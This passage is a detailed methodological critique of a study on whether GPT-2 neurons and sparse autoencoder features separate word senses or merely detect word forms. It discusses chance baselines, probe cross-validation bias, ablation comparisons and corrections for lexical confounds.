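The pooled standard deviation is 1.16, so the SSI is 0.4/1.16 = 0.34 and the neuron is sense-blind. If one riverside sentence had produced a 2 instead of a 5, the SSI would be 0.54 and the neuron would no longer be sense-blind. With this much variation, the neuron would be selective only if its two means were more than 2.3 apart.

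If the activations for each sense follow a normal distribution, the best threshold classifies 84 percent of sentences correctly at an SSI of 2, and 60 percent at 0.5. Ait Hou and Hwa describe their cut-offs as the conventional ones for large and small effects, but the usual values are 0.8 for large, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for small, so a "blind" neuron can have a modest sense preference. Such preferences add up across neurons. If 100 independent neurons each differ by 0.1 standard deviations between the senses, an ideal classifier using all of them is right about 69 percent of the time.

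### Few selective neurons and many blind ones

In each layer of GPT-2 small, between 0.72 and 0.88 percent of neurons are selective for the average word, or 22 to 27 out of 3,072. The share is also below 1 percent in every layer of BERT, ELECTRA and GPT-2 Medium. In Pythia-1B, it reaches 1.8 percent in layer 0. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute this higher share to the model's larger MLP layers, but a larger layer does not by itself raise a percentage.

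GPT-2 small also has its highest share of these neurons in layer 0, where the model has had only one attention step to use the context. If the neurons represented senses the model had worked out from the sentence, their share should grow with depth. Some may instead detect inflected forms. For example, a neuron that fires only on "arms" would seem to prefer the weapons sense of "arm".

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) had already used far more text to look for sense-specific units. They tested 297 word senses, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences using the target sense and 100 to 1,000 using other meanings of the same word. They took each unit's highest activation in each sentence and measured how well it ranked the target sentences above the others. In GPT-2 small, only 4 of the 297 senses had a unit with a near-perfect score (an average precision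 of at least 0.985). This is compatible with 22 to 27 selective neurons per layer, because a neuron with an SSI just over 2 still misclassifies about one sentence in six.

Ait Hou and Hwa then examined their form detectors, which they had found without sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of them were sense-blind and 0.1 percent were sense-selective. This is their main evidence that the neurons behind the word-form confound respond to the word itself rather than to a mixture of its meanings.

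### What chance alone gives

A neuron with no sense preference will still have slightly different means in two small samples. If its activations vary normally and both senses have n sentences, SSI × √(n/2) is the absolute value of a t statistic with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives the following chance results:

| Sentences per sense | SSI under 0.5 | SSI over 2 | Neurons over 2 in a layer of 3,072 |
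|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.3% | 41 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.03% | 0.9 |
| 15 | 82% | 0.0008% | 0.02 |

#### The 67.3 percent

Ait Hou and Hwa had 10.3 sentences per sense on average. Between 69 and 73 percent of neurons without any preference would fall under 0.5 by chance, depending on how that number varied between words. The result for form detectors, 67.3 percent, is slightly lower, so it does not suggest that the remaining third distinguish senses. The result would be about the same if 93 percent of form detectors had no preference and 7 percent had a strong one, or if every form detector had a slight preference of 0.2 standard deviations.

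The test is even less informative about individual neurons. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron whose true difference is 0.5 standard deviations falls under the cut-off in about 48 percent of samples, and one whose true difference is 1 standard deviation does so in about 13 percent. *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, a guide to common errors in brain imaging, warns that failing to reject the hypothesis of no difference does not confirm it.

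Ait Hou and Hwa do not report what share of all neurons are blind to word sense, so we cannot tell whether form detectors are unusually blind. Most neurons probably have little or no preference between the two senses of any given word, in which case that share would also be around 70 percent. The 67.3 percent would then be consistent with form detectors ignoring word sense, but it would not distinguish them from other neurons.

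In GPT-2, selective neurons make up 0.1 percent of form detectors and about 0.8 percent of all neurons. The definition of a form detector explains part of this gap, because it favours neurons that respond similarly to both senses.

#### The share under 1 percent

If the noise is normal, chance cannot account for all the selective neurons. If every word had ten sentences per sense, 0.03 percent of neurons without a preference would exceed 2. If the words were spread evenly between 5 and 15 sentences per sense, about 0.2 percent would. The figure would be highest, at about 0.6 percent, if 47 percent of the words had 5 sentences per sense and the rest had 15. Even that is below 0.72 percent, the lowest share of neurons exceeding 2 in any layer of GPT-2.

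The number of genuine cases remains unclear, because about 4, 29 or 81 percent of the neurons labelled selective would be false positives under these three assumptions. Ait Hou and Hwa report that lowering the cut-off to 1.5 roughly doubles the count, which they take as a sign that the pattern is robust. But with an even spread of 5 to 15 sentences, the share of neurons that pass by chance would rise from 0.2 to 1.0 percent, and that rise is about as large as the whole increase they report.

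Even a real difference between the two sets of sentences may come from something other than word sense. The sentences are drawn from longer passages in SemCor, and one passage about rivers may supply several of the riverside sentences. A neuron that responds to the passage's subject or style could then appear to distinguish the senses of "bank".

### Probes that score below 50 percent

Ait Hou and Hwa next trained logistic regression probes to predict the sense of a word from groups of neurons. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a probe on all sentences but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every sentence. They ran a second set of probes to detect the word form:

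| Neurons | Accuracy on sense | Accuracy on word form |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 91.1% | about 85% |
| Random | 68.9% | about 85% |
| Blind | 41.9% | about 85% |

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that blind neurons encode the word but not its sense. The word-form results provide little support for treating blind neurons as special, because random and selective neurons did equally well. For sense, they call 41.9 percent accuracy "near chance", but guessing between two equally common senses should be right half the time. With only 1,000 independent predictions, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so an 8-point shortfall would be hard to attribute to random variation.

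Leave-one-out testing can cause such a shortfall. Suppose a word has ten sentences per sense. Removing one lender sentence leaves nine lender sentences and ten riverside sentences, so a probe that has learned only which sense is more common will predict "riverside", which is wrong. Removing a riverside sentence produces the opposite error. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random data using the auROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random example of the positive class than to one of the negative class. Regularised logistic regression averaged 0.23, when it should have scored 0.5 on random data. Ait Hou and Hwa's probes also used strong regularisation, which keeps predictions close to the average of the training labels and makes this bias worse.

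Choosing the neurons on the same sentences can have a similar effect. For example, a neuron might have a mean activation of exactly 5 for both the ten lender sentences and the riverside sentences. Holding out a lender sentence with an activation of 7 lowers the mean of the other nine to 4.78, while the riverside mean stays at 5. A probe that picks the nearer mean will therefore assign the held-out sentence to the riverside sense. If the held-out lender sentence has an activation of 3 instead, the other nine average 5.22, and the probe again picks the riverside sense. The probe is wrong about every held-out sentence whose activation is not exactly 5, because the two means are equal in the full data and removing a sentence moves the mean for its sense away from that sentence's activation.

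In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) found in simulations that accuracy tends to fall below chance when the correlations between features and labels vary less than they would in random data. Selecting blind neurons also narrows the spread of these correlations. With 20 sentences and no true preference, the correlations between neurons and sense labels have a standard deviation of about 0.23, but among neurons with an SSI under 0.5 it is about 0.14. In their study, the narrowing came from removing a confounding variable from the whole dataset, and the bias disappeared when they repeated the removal inside each training set.

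The selection has the opposite effect on selective neurons. For a word with five sentences per sense, 41 neurons in every layer would look selective by chance alone, and they would appear to separate the same ten sentences well. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls choosing and testing on the same data circular analysis, or double dipping. The 91.1 percent is therefore probably too high and the 41.9 percent too low, unless Ait Hou and Hwa chose the neurons again for each held-out sentence, which they do not mention doing.

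Another of their experiments suggests that blind neurons carry information about sense. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, this time with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the sentences at a time. In GPT-2, classifiers using blind neurons were 83.6 percent accurate, compared with 89.8 percent for the most selective quarter of neurons and 88.3 percent for all neurons. Some of this accuracy may come from guessing the more common sense. Still, the gap between blind and selective neurons was about 6 points, much smaller than the 49 points in the leave-one-out test.

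### Control tasks

A high probe accuracy may also reflect what the probe itself has learned, as Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed with an older language model, ELMo. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which every distinct word received a random part of speech that stayed the same in all contexts. A probe can only solve this task by memorising the label of each word. They subtracted the control accuracy from the real one and named the difference selectivity, which is unrelated to the SSI:

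| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could nearly match that accuracy on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

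The original control task does not work for the senses of a single word, because it would give every sentence containing "bank" the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to this design even for parts of speech, since the control task would label "love" always as a noun or always as a verb, although real text uses it as both.

Another problem is that a control task can be easy when the model represents word identity clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. It would have ranked as the least selective probe on the control task, but it ranked as the most selective on the paper's other tests. Even a simple probe could score well on a control task when applied to a group of form detectors, because they represent word identity.

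A better control for word senses is to shuffle the sense labels among sentences that contain the same word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for a different confound, the position of a hidden state in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, separately within each cross-validation fold, and trains control probes on them in the same way as the real probes. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 auROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

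Comparing groups of neurons also requires the same type of probe for each, as Ait Hou and Hwa used. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the dimensions of word representations by how informative they seemed. In some cases, one type of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. Antverg and Belinkov also found that the dimensions that best predict a property are not always the ones the model uses, and a probe cannot show which ones the model uses.

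### Removing neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa used mean-ablation to test what the neurons contribute. Mean-ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the dataset, so the neuron no longer carries information about the current text. They ablated neurons in all layers of GPT-2 at the position of the target word, with 142 neurons per group, and averaged the results over 53 words.

They then measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well, on sentences with each sense. Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes:

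| Neurons removed | Specificity | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Removing the sense-B neurons made sense-B sentences much harder to predict and barely affected the others. The result for sense A is weaker. Removing its neurons changed perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.55, whereas removing random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the other direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as removing blind ones, which matches the average of the two selective groups. For sense A alone, the ratio is 2.8 against blind neurons and 2.1 against random ones. The paper gives no error estimates for these figures, and because specificity is an absolute value, noise alone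 makes it positive.

Other measurements are consistent with this. GPT-2 assigned more probability to words that fit the correct sense, such as "loan" or "river" after "bank", in 73 percent of cases. Removing selective neurons lowered that share by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for blind neurons. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the next-token probabilities three to five times as much as removing blind or random ones. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

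Replacing a neuron's activation with its average might favor selective neurons in all these comparisons. A neuron that activates at 8 when "bank" means a lender and at 2 when it means a riverside is far from its average for at least one sense, so the replacement changes the model's state considerably. A neuron that doesn't distinguish the senses may already be close to its average, in which case the replacement changes little, whatever the neuron represents.

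If blind neurons represented the word "bank", removing them should make the following text harder to predict for both senses, but the effect is small. Perhaps other neurons carry the same information. But a neuron can also have a low SSI without responding to "bank" in particular, since the definition requires only above-median activation.

### A more reliable version of the test

Showing that a neuron is blind to word sense requires a confidence interval for the difference between senses that lies entirely within ±0.5 standard deviations. With ten sentences per sense, a 90 percent interval extends about 0.78 standard deviations in each direction, which is too wide for any neuron to pass this test. A neuron with no preference would need about 70 sentences per sense to pass four times out of five. The sentences should come from many different passages, and the target word should be the same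 token in all of them so that inflection and capitalization don't affect the result.

A researcher can choose the neurons on one half of the sentences and train and test the probe on the other half. If there are too few sentences to split, the researcher has to choose the neurons again in every fold, using only the training sentences. Each fold should also hold out the same number of sentences per sense. Austin and colleagues found that holding out one example of each class brought the average auROC on random data back to 0.50. For leave-one-out tests, they propose removing one random training example of the opposite class each time.

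Shuffling the sense labels within each word and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of neurons, shows what results to expect by chance. Unlike using the t distribution, this does not assume normal noise. If several sentences come from one passage, their labels should move as a unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such baselines and notes that the smallest p-value from B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). Twenty shuffles are therefore enough to test one overall result at the 5 percent level, such as the share of form detectors that are blind.

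Testing many neurons requires a correction for the number of tests. The same paper is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the researchers had deliberately left out this kind of correction. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing them all on a single word at a 5 percent threshold would yield about 1,800 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the noise is normally distributed, a neuron would then need an SSI of about 3.2 with ten sentences per sense, and about 8 with five. Shuffling ten sentences per sense could not show that any single neuron meets the corrected threshold, because 20 sentences can be divided into two groups of ten in only 92,378 ways.

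Form detectors have high average activations on their word, so they should be compared with other neurons that have similar averages on the same sentences. If 67 percent of those neurons are also under 0.5, then neurons that fire steadily on a word are not unusually insensitive to its sense. For ablation, the groups should also match in how much replacement changes their activations, weighted by the size of each neuron's output weights.

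## Correcting the score and removing the word-form signal

A neuron that fires steadily on "bank" may get a high polysemanticity score only because of the shared word. Ait Hou and Hwa propose two corrections. One lowers the neuron's score after it is computed, and the other removes part of the layer's activations before scoring.

### Lowering the score

The adjusted score changes only form detectors, the neurons that track a particular word. If a form detector has a raw score of s and the mean score in its layer is m, its new score is

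s_adjusted = s − R_lex × m

where R_lex is the layer's excess of same-word overlap over same-meaning overlap, divided by the full range of overlap. All other neurons keep their raw scores.

In layer 6 of GPT-2, R_lex is 0.423. If the mean score there were 0.40, the correction would subtract 0.423 × 0.40 = 0.169 from every form detector's score. If the cut-off for calling a neuron polysemantic were 0.50, a detector for "bank" with a raw score of 0.60 would drop to 0.431 and no longer be flagged, while one with a raw score of 0.70 would drop to 0.531 and stay flagged. In GPT-2, the correction reclassifies between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons.

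These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper does not define the "standard" score that it corrects. Anyone who wants to apply the correction has to look for the definition in the released code. The definition affects the percentages because the correction reclassifies only form detectors with scores just above the cut-off, between 0.50 and 0.669 in this example. A score that placed fewer neurons in that range would lead to fewer reclassifications.

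The result also depends on which neurons count as form detectors. The average neuron in a layer can be a form detector for six or seven words, so if one word is enough for a neuron to count, the correction could apply to much of the layer. Applying it to every neuron would be the same as raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.669.

R_lex is also a doubtful multiplier because it is zero when word form and meaning contribute equally. The formula would then subtract nothing, although half of the added overlap would come from word form. If meaning contributed more than form, R_lex would be negative and the correction would raise the scores of form detectors. Multiplying by form's share of the added overlap, (1 + R_lex)/2, avoids both problems. In layer 6 this share is about 0.71, so each form detector's score would fall by 0.285, and the neuron with a raw score of 0.70 would drop to 0.415.

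A better multiplier would still be an average over a whole layer, so a correction for a single neuron has to use that neuron's own activations. The formula subtracts the same amount from a neuron that responds only to "bank" as from one that responds to "bank", dice and poetry. It can therefore remove the flag from the second neuron, which mixes unrelated things, and can leave the first flagged if that neuron's raw score is high enough.

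The formula sensibly uses a separate value for each layer, because the influence of word form changes with depth, and not always steadily. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the current token from hidden states in models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes did worst around the middle layers, improved somewhat in later layers, and got worse again near the end.

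### Removing the directions that separate synonyms

For the second correction, Ait Hou and Hwa average a layer's activations for a word, do the same for a synonym, and subtract the synonym's average from the word's. The shared meaning should largely cancel, leaving the difference in word form. They ran principal component analysis on 62 such differences. This method finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. They call the space of the leading directions the lexical identity subspace. To remove a direction v of length 1 from the activations a, they compute

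a − (a·v)v

The effect is easy to follow in the earlier example of a four-neuron layer, with neurons for the word "bank", the word "lender", lending and rivers. Subtracting "lender" from "bank" in its lending sense gives (8, −8, 0, 0), so the lending neuron cancels. Removing this direction changes the activations as follows:

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "bank", lending sense | (8, 0, 6, 0) | (4, 4, 6, 0) |
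| "bank", river sense | (8, 0, 0, 6) | (4, 4, 0, 6) |
| "lender" | (0, 8, 6, 0) | (4, 4, 6, 0) |

The cosine similarity between the two senses of "bank" falls from 0.64 to 0.47, and the similarity between "bank" and "lender" rises from 0.36 to 1. If unrelated words keep a similarity of 0, R_lex drops from 0.28 to −0.53.

The two senses of "bank" still overlap because the removed direction only distinguishes "bank" from "lender". The projection keeps what the two words have in common, which separates them both from a word such as "piano". It also changes what each entry means. The entry for the "lender" neuron is now 4 on sentences about a bank, although the neuron did not activate on them. The corrected activations can therefore be used to compare whole layers, but not to count what a single neuron responds to.

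The result also depends on which sentences are averaged. If the sentences for "bank" use both senses equally, the difference from "lender" becomes (8, −8, −3, 3), which includes some of the contrast between lending and rivers. Removing that direction would erase part of the meaning along with the word-form signal.

#### Results in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B

The gap in this table is the overlap of same-word pairs with different meanings (PS) minus the overlap of synonym pairs (SYN), averaged over layers:

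| Directions removed | Gap in GPT-2 | R_lex in GPT-2 | Gap in Pythia-1B | R_lex in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | Below 0 | −0.032 | Below 0 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing twenty directions lowers R_lex by 37 to 51 percent. Those directions make up 0.7 percent of the dimensions of a layer in GPT-2 and 0.2 percent in Pythia-1B. The gap shrinks by 61 percent in GPT-2 and 66 percent in Pythia-1B. R_lex falls less than the gap because its denominator, the full range of overlap, also shrinks.

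Dividing each gap by its R_lex gives that range. If the contributions of form and meaning add, we can estimate each from the two numbers. In GPT-2, form's contribution falls from about 0.15 to 0.08, while meaning's stays at about 0.03. In Pythia-1B, form's falls from 0.13 to 0.07, and meaning's rises slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04. These estimates are rough, because an average of ratios over layers differs from a ratio of averages. But they suggest that the method removes nearly half of the effect of a shared word while largely preserving the effect of a shared meaning, which is more encouraging than the fall in R_lex alone.

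The starting value of 0.65 for GPT-2 is higher than 0.48, the average of the R_lex values that Ait Hou and Hwa report for the model's 12 layers, so this experiment probably used different words or a different calculation.

The signs of the changes in overlap are also inconsistent with the reported gaps. For the removal of 20 directions from GPT-2, the paper lists a rise of 0.019 for PS and a fall of 0.054 for SYN. Those changes would widen the gap from 0.119 to 0.192, but in the same table it narrows to 0.047. Reversing both signs gives 0.046, and the same reversal reproduces five of the six reported gaps to within 0.001. The exception is the removal of ten directions from GPT-2, where it gives 0.079 instead of 0.087.

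The signs are therefore probably reversed, meaning that same-word overlap fell and synonym overlap rose, as in the four-neuron example. If so, the paper explains why same-word overlap should rise and synonym overlap should fall when the opposite happened. Rerunning the released code would check this.

With the signs reversed, most of the narrowing comes from synonyms becoming more similar. The estimates above imply that unrelated words also became more similar in GPT-2, by about 0.05. This makes sense because the method deletes directions that distinguish words.

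#### How many directions to remove

If sharing a word had no effect, same-word pairs with different meanings (PS) would overlap no more than pairs of unrelated words (CL), so PS − CL is a better guide than the gap to when to stop removing directions. Ait Hou and Hwa use the gap, and consider the confound eliminated at 50 directions because the gap has turned negative. But a gap of zero only means that sharing a word and sharing a meaning add equal amounts of overlap.

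Fifty directions is also a large number to take from 62 differences, which can span at most 62 dimensions. Removing them deletes most of what distinguishes those words from their synonyms, so the researcher needs to test on words that were not used to find the directions. The researcher also needs to compare the result with that of removing 50 other high-variance directions, since a few such directions can dominate cosine similarity.

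Removing directions may not remove all influence of word form. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether models place a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. The models made the most errors in the middle layers, where linear probes also recovered the token least accurately. The test used representations of whole sentences, not MLP neurons, but it suggests that wording can affect similarity even where tokens are hard to recover.

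### Gains in practice

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether separating form from meaning helps with practical tasks. In the Wikipedia sense-classification test, the most sense-selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons scored 89.8 percent, compared with 83.6 percent for sense-blind neurons, but it beat all neurons together by only 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the selective quarter requires sense labels, and the test did not use the adjusted score or the lexical identity subspace.

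The gain was also small for knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter one fact while leaving others intact. Edits restricted to sense-selective neurons had a selectivity of 0.540, 4 percent higher than the 0.519 in the comparison condition. The p-value of 0.002 suggests that the difference is real.

Rizwan and colleagues found independent evidence that edits spread through shared wording. They changed facts with an editing method called AlphaEdit, then tested the models on prompts about unrelated facts. The top answer changed on 56.6 percent of prompts worded like the edited one and on 49.3 percent of prompts with different wording. Shared wording therefore made the side effects worse, but they were large even without it. They did not test whether choosing neurons by their sense selectivity would reduce either figure.

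### The 57 percent figure

Ait Hou and Hwa give a "confound ratio" of 57 percent as a measure of how much apparent polysemanticity comes from word form. They note that it applies only to ambiguous words, which are the only words in their dataset.

Ordinary text differs in two ways. Many words have only one meaning in practice, so two sentences that share such a word cannot make a neuron look as if it mixes two senses. Ambiguous words often have one dominant sense. Two random sentences with an ambiguous word use different senses half of the time if its two senses are equally common, but only 18 percent of the time if one sense accounts for 90 percent of uses.

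The adjusted score reclassified at most about a tenth of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, even on this dataset. The 57 percent figure is not a share of neurons, so it does not mean that more than half of the model's polysemantic neurons are really word detectors.

### Working without sense labels

The adjusted score requires sense labels, because R_lex does. Removing the lexical identity subspace from new text does not require them once its directions are known. To find the directions without labels as well, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced WordNet synonyms with 393 pairs of nearest neighbours among GPT-2's token embeddings. The resulting subspace had an overlap of 0.19 to 0.25 with the original, compared with 0.026 for random directions, so it still missed most of the original subspace. Nearest neighbours may also be variants such as " bank" and " banks", whose difference reflects inflection more than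 the identity of the word.

The simplest option is to control for the word when computing the score. For an overlap measure, researchers can compare only sentences with different target words. For ratings or clusters, they can group the top-activating texts by the token on which the neuron fired and keep one text per word form. If the neuron fired on "bank" in 18 of 20 texts, at most three texts remain. That is too few to judge whether the neuron mixes concepts, but the small number shows how strongly the neuron depends on one word.

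Another correction can be made by subtracting a neuron's average activation on a token from each of its activations on that token. A neuron that fires at 5 on every " bank" is left with 0 each time. If the two senses are equally common, a neuron that fires at 8 for lenders and 2 for riversides is left with 3 and −3, so its preference for lenders remains visible. The average is unreliable for rare tokens, and it depends on how often each sense occurs in the texts.

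An alternative baseline is the neuron's activation on the token without any context. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) used this idea to keep token identity out of the features an SAE learns. It gave the SAE a lookup table with one vector per token, initialized from the model's activations on that token alone. In layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the prediction loss by 7.6 percent without the table and 4.5 percent with it. The token alone therefore accounts for a useful part of the activations even halfway through a larger model. For GPT-2's neurons, the same baseline would take 50,257 very short runs, one for each token in the vocabulary.

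Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, split GPT-2 small's residual stream into orthogonal subspaces. Their method rotates the space until each activation has a close neighbour within every subspace, which tends to make the subspaces independent. One subspace consistently encoded the current token, and others encoded the previous token, the position and the topic. Because the subspaces are orthogonal, a neuron's weighted sum u·x splits exactly into one part per subspace, apart from the rescaling step. This split could show how much of the neuron's input comes from the current token. However, the evidence for the current-token subspace comes from inspecting examples, because the five quantitative tests covered other information, such as the previous token and the position of a sentence's subject.

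Sense labels could also be assigned automatically. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) compared methods that group a word's uses into senses without a dictionary. On data from SemCor, no unsupervised method beat putting all uses of a word into one group. The sample included many words with a single sense, for which one group is always right, so the methods might do better on words with two distant senses.

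Asking a language model to choose among dictionary senses looks more promising. *Inspicio* (2026) cites an evaluation by Meconi and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, performed nearly as well as specialised systems but worse than expert annotators. Such labels would make it practical to collect the roughly 70 sentences per sense needed to test one neuron reliably, provided that people check a sample for each word.

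## Running the same test on sparse autoencoder features

GPT-2's training did not require each neuron to respond to only one thing, so a neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" is not very surprising. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to obtain features that each represent one thing. If an SAE feature fires for both senses, either the SAE has failed to separate two concepts or the feature represents the word itself.

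An SAE feature computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, much as a neuron does, but its own activation is exactly zero on most tokens. We can therefore tell whether it fires without choosing a cut-off.

### How many active features are blind

Ait Hou and Hwa took ready-made SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream, one set with about 32,000 features per layer and one with about 128,000, and tested them on their SemCor words. A feature is active for a word if it fires in more than 30 percent of the sentences for at least one of the two senses. It is sense-blind if it fires for both senses and its mean activations differ by less than 0.5 standard deviations. The collision ratio is the share of active features that are blind:

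| Layer | Active features per word (32,000) | Blind features per word (32,000) | Collision ratio (32,000) | Collision ratio (128,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 4.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the ratios ran from 19 to 36 percent. The printed ratios are higher than those calculated from the averages beside them. In layer 11, for example, 3.9 out of 18.4 is 21 percent, but the printed ratio is 28.9 percent. Averaging each word's own ratio could produce such a gap, but the paper does not explain it.

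According to the paper's abstract, 18 to 36 percent of features blend senses. These are percentages of the few dozen features active for a typical word, not of the whole dictionary, and the same feature can count again for every word it fires on. There is no matching ratio for MLP neurons, so the table cannot show whether SAE features separate senses better than neurons do.

With about ten sentences per sense, the label "blind" is as unreliable for a single SAE feature as for a single neuron.

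Ait Hou and Hwa conclude from the similar ratios that a larger dictionary does not resolve the confound. That seems right for these two sizes. In layer 8 the ratio rises, but mainly because fewer features are active in the larger dictionary (15.2 per word). The number of blind features falls only from 2.7 to 2.6.

### Feature 5132

The paper's main example is feature 5132 in the smaller layer 8 dictionary. It is blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell", and fires on 47.5 percent of inputs. An automatic label describes it as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale. Ait Hou and Hwa argue convincingly that a feature this active cannot represent such a narrow category, but it does not follow that the feature encodes word form, as they also conclude.

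Feature 5132 is blind for 232 of 407 words, or 57 percent. A feature that fired at random in 47.5 percent of sentences, always at the same strength and regardless of the word or its sense, would produce a similar result. With ten sentences per sense, it would be blind for about 53 percent of words if "fires for both senses" means firing in more than 30 percent of the sentences for each sense, and for about 69 percent if firing once for each sense is enough. The count of 232 is therefore no evidence that Feature 5132 responds to words at all.

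One feature of this kind can also strongly affect the collision ratio. If the layer 8 averages cover all 407 words, feature 5132 contributes 0.57 of the 2.7 blind features per word, about a fifth.

It is unclear what feature 5132 responds to, but it could plausibly be position in the text. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists this dictionary as part of a release by OpenAI. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) examined the most active features in OpenAI's SAEs for this layer. The top two were always the same. One grows more active later in a text and fires on about 40 percent of tokens. The other grows more active towards the start, excluding the first token, and fires on about 35 percent. The second would probably fire more often on separate short sentences like SemCor's, where every word is near the start. Plotting feature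 5132's activation against position would test whether it responds to position.

### Sense-blind does not mean form-detecting

A feature that is blind for "bank" detects the form only if it also fires more for "bank" than for other words. Many blind features do not:

| The SAE feature fires on | Blind for "bank" | Blind for "match" | Detects the form "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| every "bank" | Yes | No, it is silent | Yes |
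| every noun | Yes | Yes | No |
| tokens near the start of a text | Yes, if both senses occur at similar positions | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| "bank" as lender only | No | No, it is silent | No |

If a feature is blind for hundreds of unrelated words, that is therefore evidence against it detecting any one of them. Ait Hou and Hwa's form-detector score, which compares a unit's activation on a word with its activation on other words, is a better test, but they report it only for neurons.

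Gao and colleagues offer another useful measure, the effective number of tokens. For each token v in the vocabulary, take the feature's average squared activation on v and divide it by the sum of these averages over all tokens. If the result is p(v), the measure is

m = exp(−Σ p(v) log p(v))

The measure m equals k for a feature that is equally active on k tokens and silent on the rest, so a feature that responds equally to " bank" and " Bank" and to nothing else would have an m of 2. About a quarter of the features studied formed a cluster in which m was always below 100. Among the rest, m sometimes reached 1,000. Calculating m for feature 5132 would show how far it is from detecting a word.

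### Features that fire on much of the text

Features as active as 5132 are fairly common. They are called dense features, and researchers have disagreed about whether they are worth keeping. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are a by-product of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, removed those features' directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so dense features seem to reflect something in the model.

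Sun and colleagues identified several types of dense feature. Some track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others affect how certain the model's prediction is, or favour next tokens that begin with a given letter. In early layers, many fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The SemCor test uses only nouns and verbs, so a feature of this last type would fire on most of the test's target words in either sense, adding to the collision ratio without detecting a word form. The team could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, so feature 5132 may also belong to a type that nobody has described.

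Some dense features in the middle layers pose another problem for any count of concepts, because they come in opposite pairs that mark different subjects in different texts. In one text, one member of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features fired on health care and on a press conference. When the team pushed the model's activations towards one member, the continuation often moved towards the subject that member marked in that text. A language model then judged which feature's examples each continuation resembled. The result was uncertain in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

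Such a feature would look highly polysemantic from a list of its topics. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may work more like a register, where the model tracks the current subject, but they cannot rule out that it represents one general property that is hard to describe.

### Does the strongest feature change with the sense?

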